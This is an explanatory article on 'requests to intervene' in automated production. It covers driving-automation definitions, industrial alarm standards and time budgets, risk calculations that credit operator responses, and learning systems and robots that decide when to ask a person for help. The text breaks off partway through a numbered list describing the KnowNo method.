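# The request to intervene in Industry 4.0 production: when automated systems call a human operator, and what follows

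## What a request to intervene is and how the term reached the factory

A request to intervene is a signal from an automated system that a person must take over, correct or stop a process, usually within a limited time, because the system can no longer handle it alone. The phrase comes from automated driving, where it has a narrow technical meaning. In 2022 three legal scholars applied it to Industry 4.0, a name for manufacturing in which networked machines make many decisions without a person. Factories used such signals long before they had this name. When a machine jams or a temperature drifts out of range, a lamp or horn alerts the operator watching the process, who has to respond.

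### The five parts of a call

*Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2018) describes a case from a yoghurt plant. Cardboard trays full of cups fall off a conveyor belt, and the machines stop. Operators pick up the trays, clean up and restart the machines, but the same thing happens seven minutes later. This repeats until the shift changes and an incoming operator, who knows the problem, wipes the belt with a wet sponge. The fault does not return for the rest of the shift. Trays rubbing on the belt had left a layer of dust that reduced its grip, so each tray turned about 85 degrees instead of 90, then tilted and fell in the next section.

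A call of this kind has five parts. The trigger is the condition that the automation cannot deal with, here a tray off the belt. The dust itself triggered nothing, because no designer could have foreseen the need for a dust sensor. The signal is whatever alerts the operator. On packaging lines this is often a signal pillar, a set of coloured lamps like a traffic light, which flashes red and sounds a tone when a machine stops or runs out of packaging material. The time budget is how long the operator has to act before it is too late. In the yoghurt plant it is generous, because although machines further up the line may also have to stop and food eventually spoils, nothing dangerous builds up. The human action was to clear and restart the line, until somebody tried the sponge. The fallback is what the system does if nobody answers. The yoghurt line stays stopped, which is a safe state, meaning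 a condition in which the process can remain without harming anyone.

### The definition in automated driving

In a car, the same five parts happen within seconds, and the fallback is less comfortable. The technical definition comes from the standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in January 2014 and published the current edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in April 2021. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) still describe J3016 as the prevalent taxonomy, but they find that it poorly matches what users, manufacturers and policymakers understand and need, and urge a revision.

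J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and only Level 3 has a request to intervene. At this level the system does all of the driving within the conditions its designers specified, but it depends on a "fallback-ready user", a person qualified to drive and able to take over. The request alerts this person to act promptly. The user either resumes driving or, if the vehicle is no longer operable, brings it to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. SAE uses "fallback" for both this human response and the system's own, a wider sense than the one given above.

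In one of SAE's examples, a motorway system needs clearly visible lane lines. It can bridge a short stretch of worn markings by following the car ahead or using a digital map. When the lines disappear for longer, it issues a request to intervene. If the user fails to respond, the system can only use a mitigation strategy such as stopping in the lane, which is a fallback but hardly puts the car in a safe state.

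SAE expects the Level 3 user to be "receptive" but not to watch the road, just as a person can notice a ringing telephone without monitoring it. Drivers at Levels 1 and 2 must supervise the system and may not wait for an alert. Receptivity also covers obvious failures that produce no request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, SAE expects the Level 3 user to feel it and step in.

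At Levels 4 and 5 the same alert would not count as a request to intervene, because the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself and the passenger is free to ignore the alert. In SAE's sense the system must depend on the operator's response, which strictly rules out the yoghurt line too. A stopped conveyor waiting for an operator looks more like what SAE calls remote assistance, as when a driverless vehicle halts in front of a large object and a remote person sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag, then instructs the vehicle to proceed. Factories use the phrase more loosely, to cover both situations, so it helps to ask how serious the consequences of any industrial request would be if nobody responded.

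### Take-over requests and transition demands

Researchers who study drivers mostly write "take-over request" for the same alert. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on such transitions and traced the inconsistencies they found to 73 of them. One inconsistency is in the meaning of "take-over time". In an influential 2013 paper by Gold and colleagues, it meant how much warning the driver gets, but in later SAE and ISO documents it means the time the driver needs before first acting. A seven-second take-over time reported in an experiment can therefore be either the warning the system gave or the time the driver took to act.

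The ISO version, as Maggi and colleagues set it out, keeps the quantities apart:

remaining action time = total time budget − (take-over time + intervention time)

The total time budget runs from the request until the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, and the intervention time is how long the person needs for the manoeuvre. If a driver has ten seconds, takes three to get hold of the wheel and four to change lane, three seconds are left over. A University of York web page on human take-over measures the budget from the onset of the event instead of the request. That budget includes the time the system takes to detect the problem and raise the alert, so slow detection uses up part of it before the person is alerted.

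Regulators use the term "transition demand." ARAI, the Automotive Research Association of India, defines it in a draft standard on automated lane keeping as a "logical and intuitive procedure" for transferring the driving task from the system to the driver. It therefore refers to a whole procedure, whereas SAE's term refers to an alert. UN Regulation 157 is the international rule on automated lane keeping. According to MarkLines, an information service for the car industry, it requires that the vehicle be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a transition demand, and that the driver be able to override the system at any time.

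The terminology is still changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators to make the role of the "driver" or "fallback user" clear and consistent across legal frameworks.

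### From the car to Industry 4.0

*A Survey on Human Machine Interaction in Industry 4.0* (Krupitzer, Lesch and colleagues, 2020) traces the term Industry 4.0 to *Industrie 4.0*, a project that the German government adopted in 2011 as part of its high-tech strategy. The term became public at the Hannover trade fair that year. The number refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computers. This one is supposed to come from cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software constantly monitors and controls a physical process, adjusts to feedback from it, and exchanges data with other machines over a network. The commercial aim is to mass-produce goods made to individual order. Some sceptics see Industry 4.0 as only a further step in the computer-integrated manufacturing of earlier decades, promoted with a good deal of marketing.

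Industry 4.0 changes the operator's job, whether or not it is a revolution. Designers have to leave a system some freedom of action if they want it to cope with situations they could not model. Krupitzer and colleagues describe the operator's responsibility as shifting from full control to partial control and supervision. Some requests to intervene will therefore arise in circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

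Costantini, Genna and Parisi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Design*, brought the term from driving into industrial production. Their article, a work of legal theory, appeared in the proceedings of IRIS, a conference on law and information technology. They start from the view that information technology, like legislation, is one of the forces that regulate society. They build a model around the concept of "technological design" to describe how law relates to technology, the individual to society, and moral values to quality standards. They then examine how design can shape the interaction between people and machines, bringing "new means of social control, especially in critical conditions". They use the request to intervene as their example of the problems this raises in industrial production.

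Under the UN lane-keeping rule, for example, if the driver is using the car's built-in display for something other than driving, the display must switch that activity off as soon as the system issues a transition demand. Nobody has to tell the driver to stop watching a film. The corresponding choices on a packaging line are which faults get a sensor and whether the control panel shows a cause or only an instruction. Müller and Oehm observe that panels on such lines mainly give operators instructions and a few basic alarms, with little information about the process. An operator with such a panel can keep clearing trays without learning about the dust.

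This way of looking at requests is useful because it makes the engineer's layout of lamps and buttons a proper subject for lawyers. How strongly design steers operators in practice is an empirical question that a theoretical model cannot answer. The phrase has not spread far beyond the article. The article's record at Costantini's university, Udine, shows no citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, and people in factories still speak of alarms and line stops.

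### Overrides, emergency stops and approvals

A request to intervene resembles several other interactions between operators and machines. A 2016 scheme by Lu and colleagues, one of those that Maggi and colleagues review, sorts transitions of control by who initiates them, who has control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. In a request to intervene, the system initiates a mandatory transition that leaves the person in control.

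An override is an operator's action that replaces or cancels what the automation is doing, whether or not a request came first. Without a request, the operator has to notice the trouble, for example by hearing an odd noise from a pump and slowing it down before any alarm sounds. With a request, much of the responsibility for noticing falls on whoever designed the detection, although SAE's example of a burst tyre shows that the absence of an alert does not always excuse the person.

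An emergency stop ends the motion without transferring a task to anyone. In a similar example from SAE International, a driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. When a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. Someone then has to decide what to do with the half-parked car, so a call for help often follows a stop, but the two are separate events.

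Routine approval also differs from a request to intervene. A line that waits for an inspector to release each batch is working as intended, and the wait doesn't mean the automation has reached a limit. In practice the distinction can be unclear. Müller and Oehm point out that faults on some packaging lines are so frequent and similar that handling them counts as a routine task, even though each one begins with a machine that cannot continue.

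### Where stopping is safe and where it is not

The pump with the odd noise is another of their examples, from a process plant, which produces chemicals, fuels or power through continuous physical and chemical processes. One possible cause is cavitation, in which the pressure in the liquid falls so low that gas bubbles form and then implode against the pump. No remedy is as simple as clearing the belt and pressing restart. The operator can raise the level in the reactor before the pump, but only if the reactor is not too full. Slowing the pump also helps, but it slows production. Changing the mix of inflows may stop the noise but ruin the product.

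The underlying reason is what Müller and Oehm call *Eigendynamik*, a process's tendency to carry on by itself. Because reactions continue and many of the materials are toxic, flammable or explosive, shutting off one part of a plant can leave a hazard developing in another. Even a harmless stop is expensive, since the plant can lose the whole product and a petrochemical process may need hours or days to restart. Losses from a pause tend to be smaller in batch plants, which make a limited quantity at a time.

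Their comparison covers process plants and "discrete processing", by which they mean making and packaging consumer goods in separate units. It is arranged below by the five parts of a call.

| Part of the call | Process industries | Discrete processing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A value such as pressure or temperature leaves its range, often inside a closed vessel | An item falls, jams or breaks, often in plain view |
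| Signal | Alarms and readings in a control room, at times too many to use | Signal pillar, machine panel or the sight of the fault |
| Time budget | Depends on the process, which keeps changing; the effect of an action may show only much later | Mostly a matter of lost output and spoilage |
| Human action | Find the cause and choose among remedies with side effects | Stop, clear, restart; call a technician if that fails |
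| Fallback | Automatic safeguards in several layers | The machine stands still |

Operators in the two settings differ accordingly in their training and in how they monitor the equipment. In Germany a process operator has typically done three years of vocational training, and field operators estimate that it takes five years to understand a whole plant. Many packaging operators get only a short introduction to the machine. Process operators actively search the displays for signs of trouble, although they also report relying on alarms to detect faults. Packaging operators mostly react, which makes them more like SAE's receptive user.

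The frequency of calls varies widely, even within packaging. Müller and Oehm cite an average of 4.5 minutes between faults on dairy packaging machines early in their working life, and 748 minutes (about twelve and a half hours) in a juice bottling plant whose machines had reached steady operation. For continuous process plants, they give five or six operator actions an hour, each lasting one to four minutes, but most of these are ordinary adjustments rather than responses to faults.

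How much operators are allowed to do when they answer a call also affects how often they are called. In one cited study, a maker of photographic paper and film let operators fix faults themselves, and machine running time rose by 6.3%. In another, operators of computer-controlled machine tools took on a wider range of tasks, and downtime fell from 150 to 26 minutes a shift. Analyses of the faults put this down to operators learning to prevent them.

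The contrast between the two industries is better supported for machinery than for operators. Müller and Oehm found little literature on operators in discrete processing, so they relied on informal observation and talks with experts, and they call the result "somewhat speculative". When they describe safety as a negligible concern there, they mean that process failures, such as spilt yoghurt, do not cause explosions. A person reaching into a stopped machine can still be hurt if it restarts. Their comparison does not cover car assembly, which they expect to differ in important ways from packaging because production is much slower and each item has its own specification. A robot cell on an assembly line, like a conveyor, can usually stop without danger to the process, but their fault rates and their description of operators may not apply to it.

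## Alarms and automatic stops: when fixed rules call the operator

The simplest way to decide when a machine should call for help is to set a limit in advance. An engineer chooses a temperature, pressure or level, and the control system alerts the operator when the process crosses it. Such a rule is easy to write down and check, but it doesn't identify why the limit was crossed. A tank may be too full because a valve has stuck, somebody has opened the wrong pipe or a pump downstream has failed, and the alarm is the same in each case. The evidence on these calls comes largely from engineering standards and risk calculations, which document how engineers expect operators to respond rather than what operators do.

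### What counts as an alarm

A common definition of an alarm comes from ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA). In the wording reproduced in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), an alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By this definition, a message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, because nobody has to respond to it. ISA-18.2 also suggests moving an alarm to another system if the operator would only have to pass the information on.

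ISA-18.2 is closely related to two other documents, EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), set up by plant companies, published EEMUA 191 as a guide in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. ISA published ISA-18.2 in 2009, revised it in 2016 and later announced that it was starting a third revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted the ISA text into an international standard, IEC 62682. Its second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers discrete processes as well as continuous and batch ones, so its practices can apply to a packaging line. The IEC committee tried to keep its terms and practices consistent with EEMUA's, so points on which all three documents agree represent one shared judgement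 rather than three separate findings.

### From normal control to the relief valve

In a process plant, an alarm is one of several defences, which normally act in a fixed order. The first is normal control, in which a controller measures the level in a tank, for example, and keeps adjusting the inlet valve. If the level rises anyway, an alarm calls the operator, who can close another valve or stop a pump. If nobody acts in time, a safety system shuts the inlet automatically. The last defences are physical devices that need neither electronics nor a person, such as an overflow pipe or a relief valve that opens under pressure.

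Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, point out that a person can recognise a false alarm and so prevent a needless shutdown. (An IPL, or independent protection layer, is a safeguard that still works when the others have failed.) Engineers therefore usually set the alarm some way below the level at which the automatic shutdown or the relief valve takes over, so that the operator can respond first and the shutdown is the fallback.

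Some processes leave operators no time to respond. According to an American Petroleum Institute guide to gas-fired heaters, quoted in the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a dangerous amount of unburnt fuel can build up in less than 10 seconds if the flame goes out while fuel is still flowing. An alarm can warn the operator of conditions that lead to a lost flame, but once the flame is out, only an automatic system is fast enough.

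### Jidoka: stop first, then call

In Toyota's factories, a machine that detects an abnormality stops first and then calls a worker to deal with it, under a rule known as *jidoka*. The idea goes back to a loom built by Sakichi Toyoda that stopped as soon as a thread broke or ran out. Workers no longer had to judge continuously whether each machine was running properly, so one person could look after several. The Japanese word sounds the same as the ordinary word for automation, but one of its characters has an extra element that means "person".

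Jidoka has four steps: detect the abnormality, stop, correct the immediate fault, then find the root cause and install a countermeasure. The yoghurt line with the dusty conveyor went through the first three steps every seven minutes. Only the operator with the wet sponge came close to the fourth, but the sponge fixed the problem for just one shift.

The rule suits looms and assembly lines, where a stopped machine is usually in a safe state, but not a reactor whose reaction continues after the feed stops. Toyota's system also includes the *andon*, a signal that calls for help in the hope of fixing a problem before the line has to stop. The andon is closer to a process alarm, because the helpers have a limited time to act.

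Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about Toyota's methods, held that jidoka brings 90% of the benefits of full automation without the expense of machines that can correct their own faults. The figure is an advocate's estimate, not a measurement. Stopping the line slows production, so the case for it depends on the belief that early stops prevent larger losses later.

### The time budget of a filling tank

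When an alarm calls the operator before an automatic stop, the alarm limit must leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose a tank fills at 2% of its volume per minute, its alarm sounds at 80%, and it overflows at 100%. The operator then has a time budget of (100 − 80) / 2 = 10 minutes. The table compares a quiet shift with an alarm flood, in which the operator takes longer to pick out this alarm from the rest.

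| Minutes needed | Quiet shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 4 |
| Diagnose the fault | 4 | 4 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| Process responds | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |
| Left from 10 minutes | 1 | −2 |

On the quiet shift, the level stops rising with a minute to spare. During the alarm flood, the operator makes the same diagnosis and takes the same action, but the response comes two minutes too late, and by then 4% of the tank's volume has spilled. The subtraction is the same as in the ISO formula for drivers, except that it also includes the time the process needs to react after the operator acts, because large valves close slowly and liquid already in the pipe keeps arriving.

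Four minutes may not be a fair allowance for diagnosis. Assessors differ widely on this number, so Bridges and colleagues set it at five minutes for a clear signal in a simple process and ten for a complex one, in both cases with a troubleshooting guide to hand. If diagnosis takes five minutes, the tank has no margin even on a quiet shift, and if it takes ten, the response comes five minutes late. Bridges and colleagues also prefer that the operator finish within half the time the process allows, which here is five minutes out of ten, but noticing, diagnosing and acting take seven.

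Setting the alarm earlier, at 60%, would give the operator 20 minutes, and half of that covers the seven minutes. But if the tank often stands at 65% in normal use, the alarm will sound when nothing is wrong, and each needless alarm makes the next real one harder to notice.

### How many alarms are too many

The main benchmarks, as the CSB collected them, are these:

| Benchmark | Where it comes from |
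|---|---|
| More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is a flood | ISA-18.2 and several other guides |
| Less than about 1% of the time in flood, over at least 30 days | ISA-18.2 |
| After an upset, 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes is "hard to cope with" | EEMUA 191, before the 2024 edition |
| After an upset, over 100 in 10 minutes is "definitely excessive", and the operator will probably stop using the system | EEMUA 191, before the 2024 edition |
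| A peak above 50 in 10 minutes calls for an assessment | ASM Consortium, an industry group on abnormal situations |

IEC 62682 likewise includes average rates, peak rates and floods among its measures. According to the ASM Consortium, 10 alarms in 10 minutes is about the most that people can analyse and react to, which leaves a minute for each. The tank alarm takes four minutes to diagnose and two to act on, so two such alarms need 12 minutes of work. The flood threshold is therefore a reasonable upper limit for simple alarms, but an operator can be overloaded well below it.

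Because 1% of a month is 7.2 hours, a plant can meet the 1% target even if one operator spends a whole seven-hour shift in a flood, as the CSB notes. The agency raised this after investigating the Toledo refinery, where operators received more than 3,700 alarms in about 12 hours before a fatal fire in 2022. In June 2024 it recommended that ISA add targets for the length and peak rate of individual floods. ISA agreed and supplied a plan and timetable, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), but the recommendation was still open in May 2025.

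ISA-18.2 describes several ways to reduce the load. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the value has moved back past the limit by a set margin. If the tank alarm has a deadband of 3%, waves that move the reading between 79% and 81% produce one alarm instead of dozens. A delay similarly filters out brief excursions. Shelving lets the operator silence a known alarm for a set period, and state-based alarming switches off alarms that have no meaning while equipment is shut down. Designers can also rank alarms by priority, although the benefit to an overloaded operator needs experimental testing.

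An operator who shelves an alarm loses a warning, and automatic suppression is safe only if the designer has foreseen every situation in which the alarm might matter.

### The nuclear industry's time rules

Nuclear engineers have long asked whether some actions must happen too quickly for a person to perform them. *Item B-17*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document, traces the question as a formal safety issue to 1978. Plants at the time relied on operators in certain emergencies. If a pipe broke and the reactor lost cooling water, operators at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting water to recirculating it. The time available depended on the size of the break.

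An early standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, limited how far a design could rely on operators. Its criteria apply to required actions, without which a safety system would not perform adequately in the accidents the plant must withstand. Optional actions may improve the outcome, but the consequences must be acceptable if nobody takes them.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) allows designers to count an operator's action in the safety analysis only if it meets the standard's time requirements. Otherwise, they must make the protection automatic or redesign the system. Its successor, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), adds methods for validating and tracking response times, so a company running a plant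 has to keep showing that its staff can meet the requirements.

One plant company redesigned the switch to recirculation, assuming that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. The redesign gave them less time to respond and in some cases interrupted the flow of water to the core. In April 1997 the NRC concluded that the change raised an "unreviewed safety question" because it departed from the basis on which the agency had licensed the plant.

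When the clock starts matters as much as the number of minutes allowed. A draft on crediting manual actions, with comments published by the NRC (2008), used thresholds of 30 and 15 minutes. A commenter asked whether each ran from the start of the event or from its detection. For the filling tank, a sensor that reacts three minutes late would leave the operator seven minutes instead of ten, so the nine-minute response would fail even without an alarm flood.

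### What the operator is worth in a risk calculation

Time rules give a yes or no. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the usual method in the process industries, attaches a number to the operator. As Chambers describes it, the analyst estimates how often a fault would start an accident with no safeguards in place, reduces that frequency for each protection layer, and compares the result with a target. If the result is too high, the plant needs more protection. In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

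frequency of harm = frequency of the fault × probability that each layer fails

Suppose the tank's level control fails once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year, and the operator is the only other defence. If the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years. If the operator fails 1 time in 2, the tank overflows once in 20 years.

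An automatic shutdown that also fails 1 time in 10 would extend the 100 years to 1,000 if it fails independently of the operator. But if the alarm and the shutdown share a level sensor that fails on 1 demand in 20, both layers fail together at least that often, and the interval is 200 years at best.

An operator's response to an alarm is usually credited with a failure probability of 0.1, which Bridges and colleagues also treat as the most credit that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) allows. An operator who fails more often than that, such as one who fails half the time, gets no credit. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit, while others credit them with reducing risk by a factor of 100. The same tank with the same operator could therefore have an estimated overflow rate of once in 10 years at one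 company and once in 1,000 years at another.

The analyst may take this credit only if the response is independent of the cause and of the other layers, the operator can complete it in time, and the company running the plant tests it, keeps records and audits them. If an operator caused the fault by opening the wrong valve, the analyst cannot count on the same operator to correct it, because the fatigue or distraction that led to the first mistake may well persist.

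Bridges and colleagues illustrate independence with a group of storage spheres. If an operator misreads the level and fails to switch away from a nearly empty sphere, an alarm based on the same level reading doesn't count as an independent safeguard, because that reading is part of the cause. A second alarm with its own transmitter could count, since the operator has more than 60 minutes to switch. For it to count, the company would also need to write a troubleshooting guide and have each operator practise the response once a year.

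Their quick check lets the analyst use 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes in total, explicit instructions, and feedback on whether the response worked, and if the response doesn't need several people. The tank's operator has less than 15 minutes, so the plant company would have to calculate or measure the operator's reliability.

### Where the one in ten comes from

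Engineers calculate it using human reliability analysis, which developed largely in the nuclear industry. According to figures Swain published in 1983, cited by Bridges and colleagues, control-room staff have a 90% chance of making a correct diagnosis if they have at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance if they have 40. A later method, SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, starts from a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors for stress, training, fatigue and other conditions.

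Bridges and colleagues use a variant with a basic rate of 0.0008 and a factor for practice, where *n* is the number of times a year that an operator answers the alarm, in drills or in earnest:

practice factor = (250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1000)^2

For one practice a year the factor is about 27.5, so the failure probability is 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022. That is well below 0.1, but it assumes ideal conditions. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, to 0.22. If instead the written procedures are no more than 75% accurate, which the method lists as normal for the process industry, the factor is 20 and the probability rises to 0.44. Slight fatigue, also listed as normal, doubles that to 0.88. An accurate troubleshooting guide removes the factor of 20, which is a good reason to write one. Most of the final figure, however, comes from multipliers that an analyst picks from a table.

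Operators' responses to alarms can instead be measured in drills. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills, covering 12 different alarm responses, at three companies in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing the alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Every operator succeeded. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

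With no failures in 98 attempts, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%, if it is fair to pool the results. The companies argue that it is, because different operators and different alarms produced the same outcome. Some individual responses were drilled only five times, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than 40%. A company would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a single response fails no more than one time in ten.

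The card also meant that operators didn't have to notice the alarm themselves, the step that fails in the tank example. The Process Improvement Institute (2011), the consultancy where Bridges works, observes that under real conditions operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict the state of the rest of the process. This may explain why Bridges and colleagues are more cautious than their own drills suggest. They put the best observed failure rate for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at 1 in 10 "or a little better", and only for companies with excellent control of working conditions. The usual credit is therefore close to the best case, although many companies treat it as the default.

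LOPA cannot reveal this problem, because the operator's reliability is one of its inputs. An analyst who enters 0.1 for the tank will get an average of 100 years between overflows, whether or not the operators are that reliable. Experience at a single plant will not correct the figure quickly either. A tank that overflows once in 100 years on average has an 82% chance of going 20 years without an overflow, and a tank that overflows once in 20 years on average still has a 37% chance. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the CSB quotes, finds it ironic that people blame operators for accidents after assuming in the risk assessment that the operators would act correctly.

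British regulators found these weaknesses in practice. After a fuel depot at Buncefield exploded in 2005, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined LOPA studies of fuel tanks and found problems including inadequate treatment of human factors and inconsistent handling of dependencies between faults and protection layers. The accident investigators had recommended a high-integrity system to prevent such tanks from overfilling, which would leave much less to the operator.

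A calculation also covers only the accidents that somebody has listed. The CSB found that designers at Toledo may have dropped an automatic valve closure because a generic LOPA indicated that a relief valve was enough. Their hazard studies did not cover the possibility that liquid could overflow through a different pipe, as it did in 2022. Bridges and colleagues state that a response cannot count as a protection layer if it requires the operator to diagnose a novel situation. This rule excludes the unforeseen calls that Industry 4.0 systems are likely to produce.

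## How learning systems and robots decide when to ask for help

A fixed limit can trigger a call to the operator only in situations that an engineer listed in advance. A learning system, which learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following written rules, can estimate its own chance of error in each case and ask a person for help when the estimate is too high. Researchers call this choice deferral. They test it mostly on image collections and on robots in laboratories or simulators, where they can count errors and requests for help exactly. In these tests, a program, a set of recorded answers or a cooperative volunteer usually takes the operator's place, so the tests provide more evidence about when a machine asks for help than about what happens afterwards.

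### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a camera on a packaging line sorts sealed trays into good and bad. A wrong decision costs *C*, a call to the operator costs *k* in time and delay, and the operator judges wrongly with probability *h*. If the machine's own error probability for a tray is *p*, the expected costs are:

acting alone = *p* × *C*

asking = *k* + *h* × *C*

Asking an operator is cheaper than letting the machine decide when *p* exceeds *k*/*C* + *h*, where *p* is the machine's chance of error, *k* is the cost of a request, *C* is the cost of an error and *h* is the operator's chance of error. With *C* = €200, *k* = €4 and *h* = 5%, the threshold is 2% + 5% = 7%. For a tray with a 10% chance of machine error, the expected cost is €20 if the machine decides and €14 if it asks. At 4%, the expected cost is €8 if the machine decides and still €14 if it asks.

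The threshold can never fall below *h*, the operator's error rate, however cheap the call. If an error costs €20,000 instead of €200, the price of the call hardly matters and the threshold is 5.02%, almost exactly *h*. The rule also leaves out the option of setting the tray aside where stopping is safe. If that costs €10, it is cheaper than asking in every case.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

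The rule depends on a reliable *p*. A system is well calibrated if it is wrong in about 4% of the cases where it estimates a 4% chance of error. Neural networks produce numbers that look like probabilities but are often poorly calibrated. If the camera reports a 4% chance of error for trays it actually gets wrong 10% of the time, it decides alone, which costs an average of €6 more per tray than asking.

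Engineers can check calibration on past cases, but the result holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. Krause, Paulheim and colleagues (2024), in *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs*, note that factory data often shift away from the training data without anyone noticing at first, and that the period when a process is being set up or refitted is especially critical. If the plant changes its cardboard supplier, the camera may report the same high confidence for trays that differ from those in its training data.

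One remedy is to estimate separately how reliable the system's own figures are. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, did this for a ship that docks itself. Their system calculates the risk of the manoeuvre and a bound on the error in its position estimate. If the risk looks low but the bound is unreliable, the system gives up full autonomy, because the apparent safety may come from a bad sensor. Over 40 runs they degraded sensors 16 times. The system detected faults in 3.2 seconds on average, and they recorded no unsafe autonomy. All the runs with faults took place in bad weather and the others in calm or moderate conditions, so the effects of faults and weather can't be separated.

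### Rejecting a case and choosing the better judge

The oldest method is classification with a reject option, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces to a 1957 article by C. K. Chow on character recognition. The classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer and picks the most likely one. If that answer's probability is too low, the classifier gives no answer and passes the case on. In the tray example, it would decline to classify any tray for which its best answer is less than 93% likely to be right.

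A single cut-off treats the operator as equally reliable on every case, but an operator may be excellent at spotting torn seals and poor at reading faint date codes. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues formulated in 2018, trains the system using the person's mistakes as well as the machine's. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, each training example includes the correct answer and the answer a person gave. The network has one output for each possible answer and one for "defer". Training always raises the score of the correct answer, but raises the "defer" score only on examples that the person got right. In use, the system calls the person whenever "defer" scores highest.

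With ideal training, the system defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine, which is the asking rule with *k* = 0. If the machine is 90% likely to be right about a seal and the operator is right about such seals 97% of the time, the system sends the tray to the operator. If the machine is also 90% likely to be right about a date code, but the operator reads such codes correctly only 85% of the time, the machine decides. The method needs cases that people have already judged, which a new production line doesn't have.

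### Handing over a moving robot

A robot arm acts continuously, so a person who takes over has to steer it for a while instead of picking one answer. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two scores to decide when to hand control to a person. The novelty score measures how much proposed movements differ between several copies of the robot's control program, each trained on a different sample of human demonstrations. Large differences suggest an unfamiliar situation. The risk score is another network's estimate of the chance that the robot will fail to complete its task. It matters because a robot threading a ring over a peg can be in a familiar position and still be about to jam.

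The robot calls when either score passes its threshold. It takes control back only when its proposed movement is close to the person's and the risk has dropped below the median of past values. This stricter condition stops control from flipping back and forth.

The thresholds are set from the share of time steps at which the user allows calls. If that share is 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of past scores lie above it. In the simulated ring task, novelty then triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. This share is easier to specify than the consequences of an error, but using it isn't the same as following the asking rule, because the robot calls at the steps with the highest scores whether its chance of failure there is 3% or 60%.

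After training with such calls, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when a person had chosen when to step in during training, and in 24 when it had learned from demonstrations only. Without either the novelty score or the risk score, it succeeded in 49. With a person available to answer calls, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

In a test of ThriftyDAgger, ten volunteers supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, calls for help when it predicts that the robot's movement would differ from a person's. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots called 7.9 times a session instead of 22.1, yet completed 9.2 tasks instead of 3.0. The volunteers also found 33 pairs of cards instead of about 18. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test involved only ten people and one simulated task.

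### Asking with a statistical guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, wanted a guarantee that would hold even with badly calibrated confidence. Their system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a cut-off for new cases. For a target of 85% correct, the basic version works like this:

1. A language model proposes four next steps for the robot, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
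2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Beforehand, the researchers run these steps on 400 example situations and record how far the model's confidence in the correct option fell short of 1.
4. They sort the 400 shortfalls and take the 341st smallest as the cut-off.
5. In a new situation, the program keeps every option whose shortfall is no larger than the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses.

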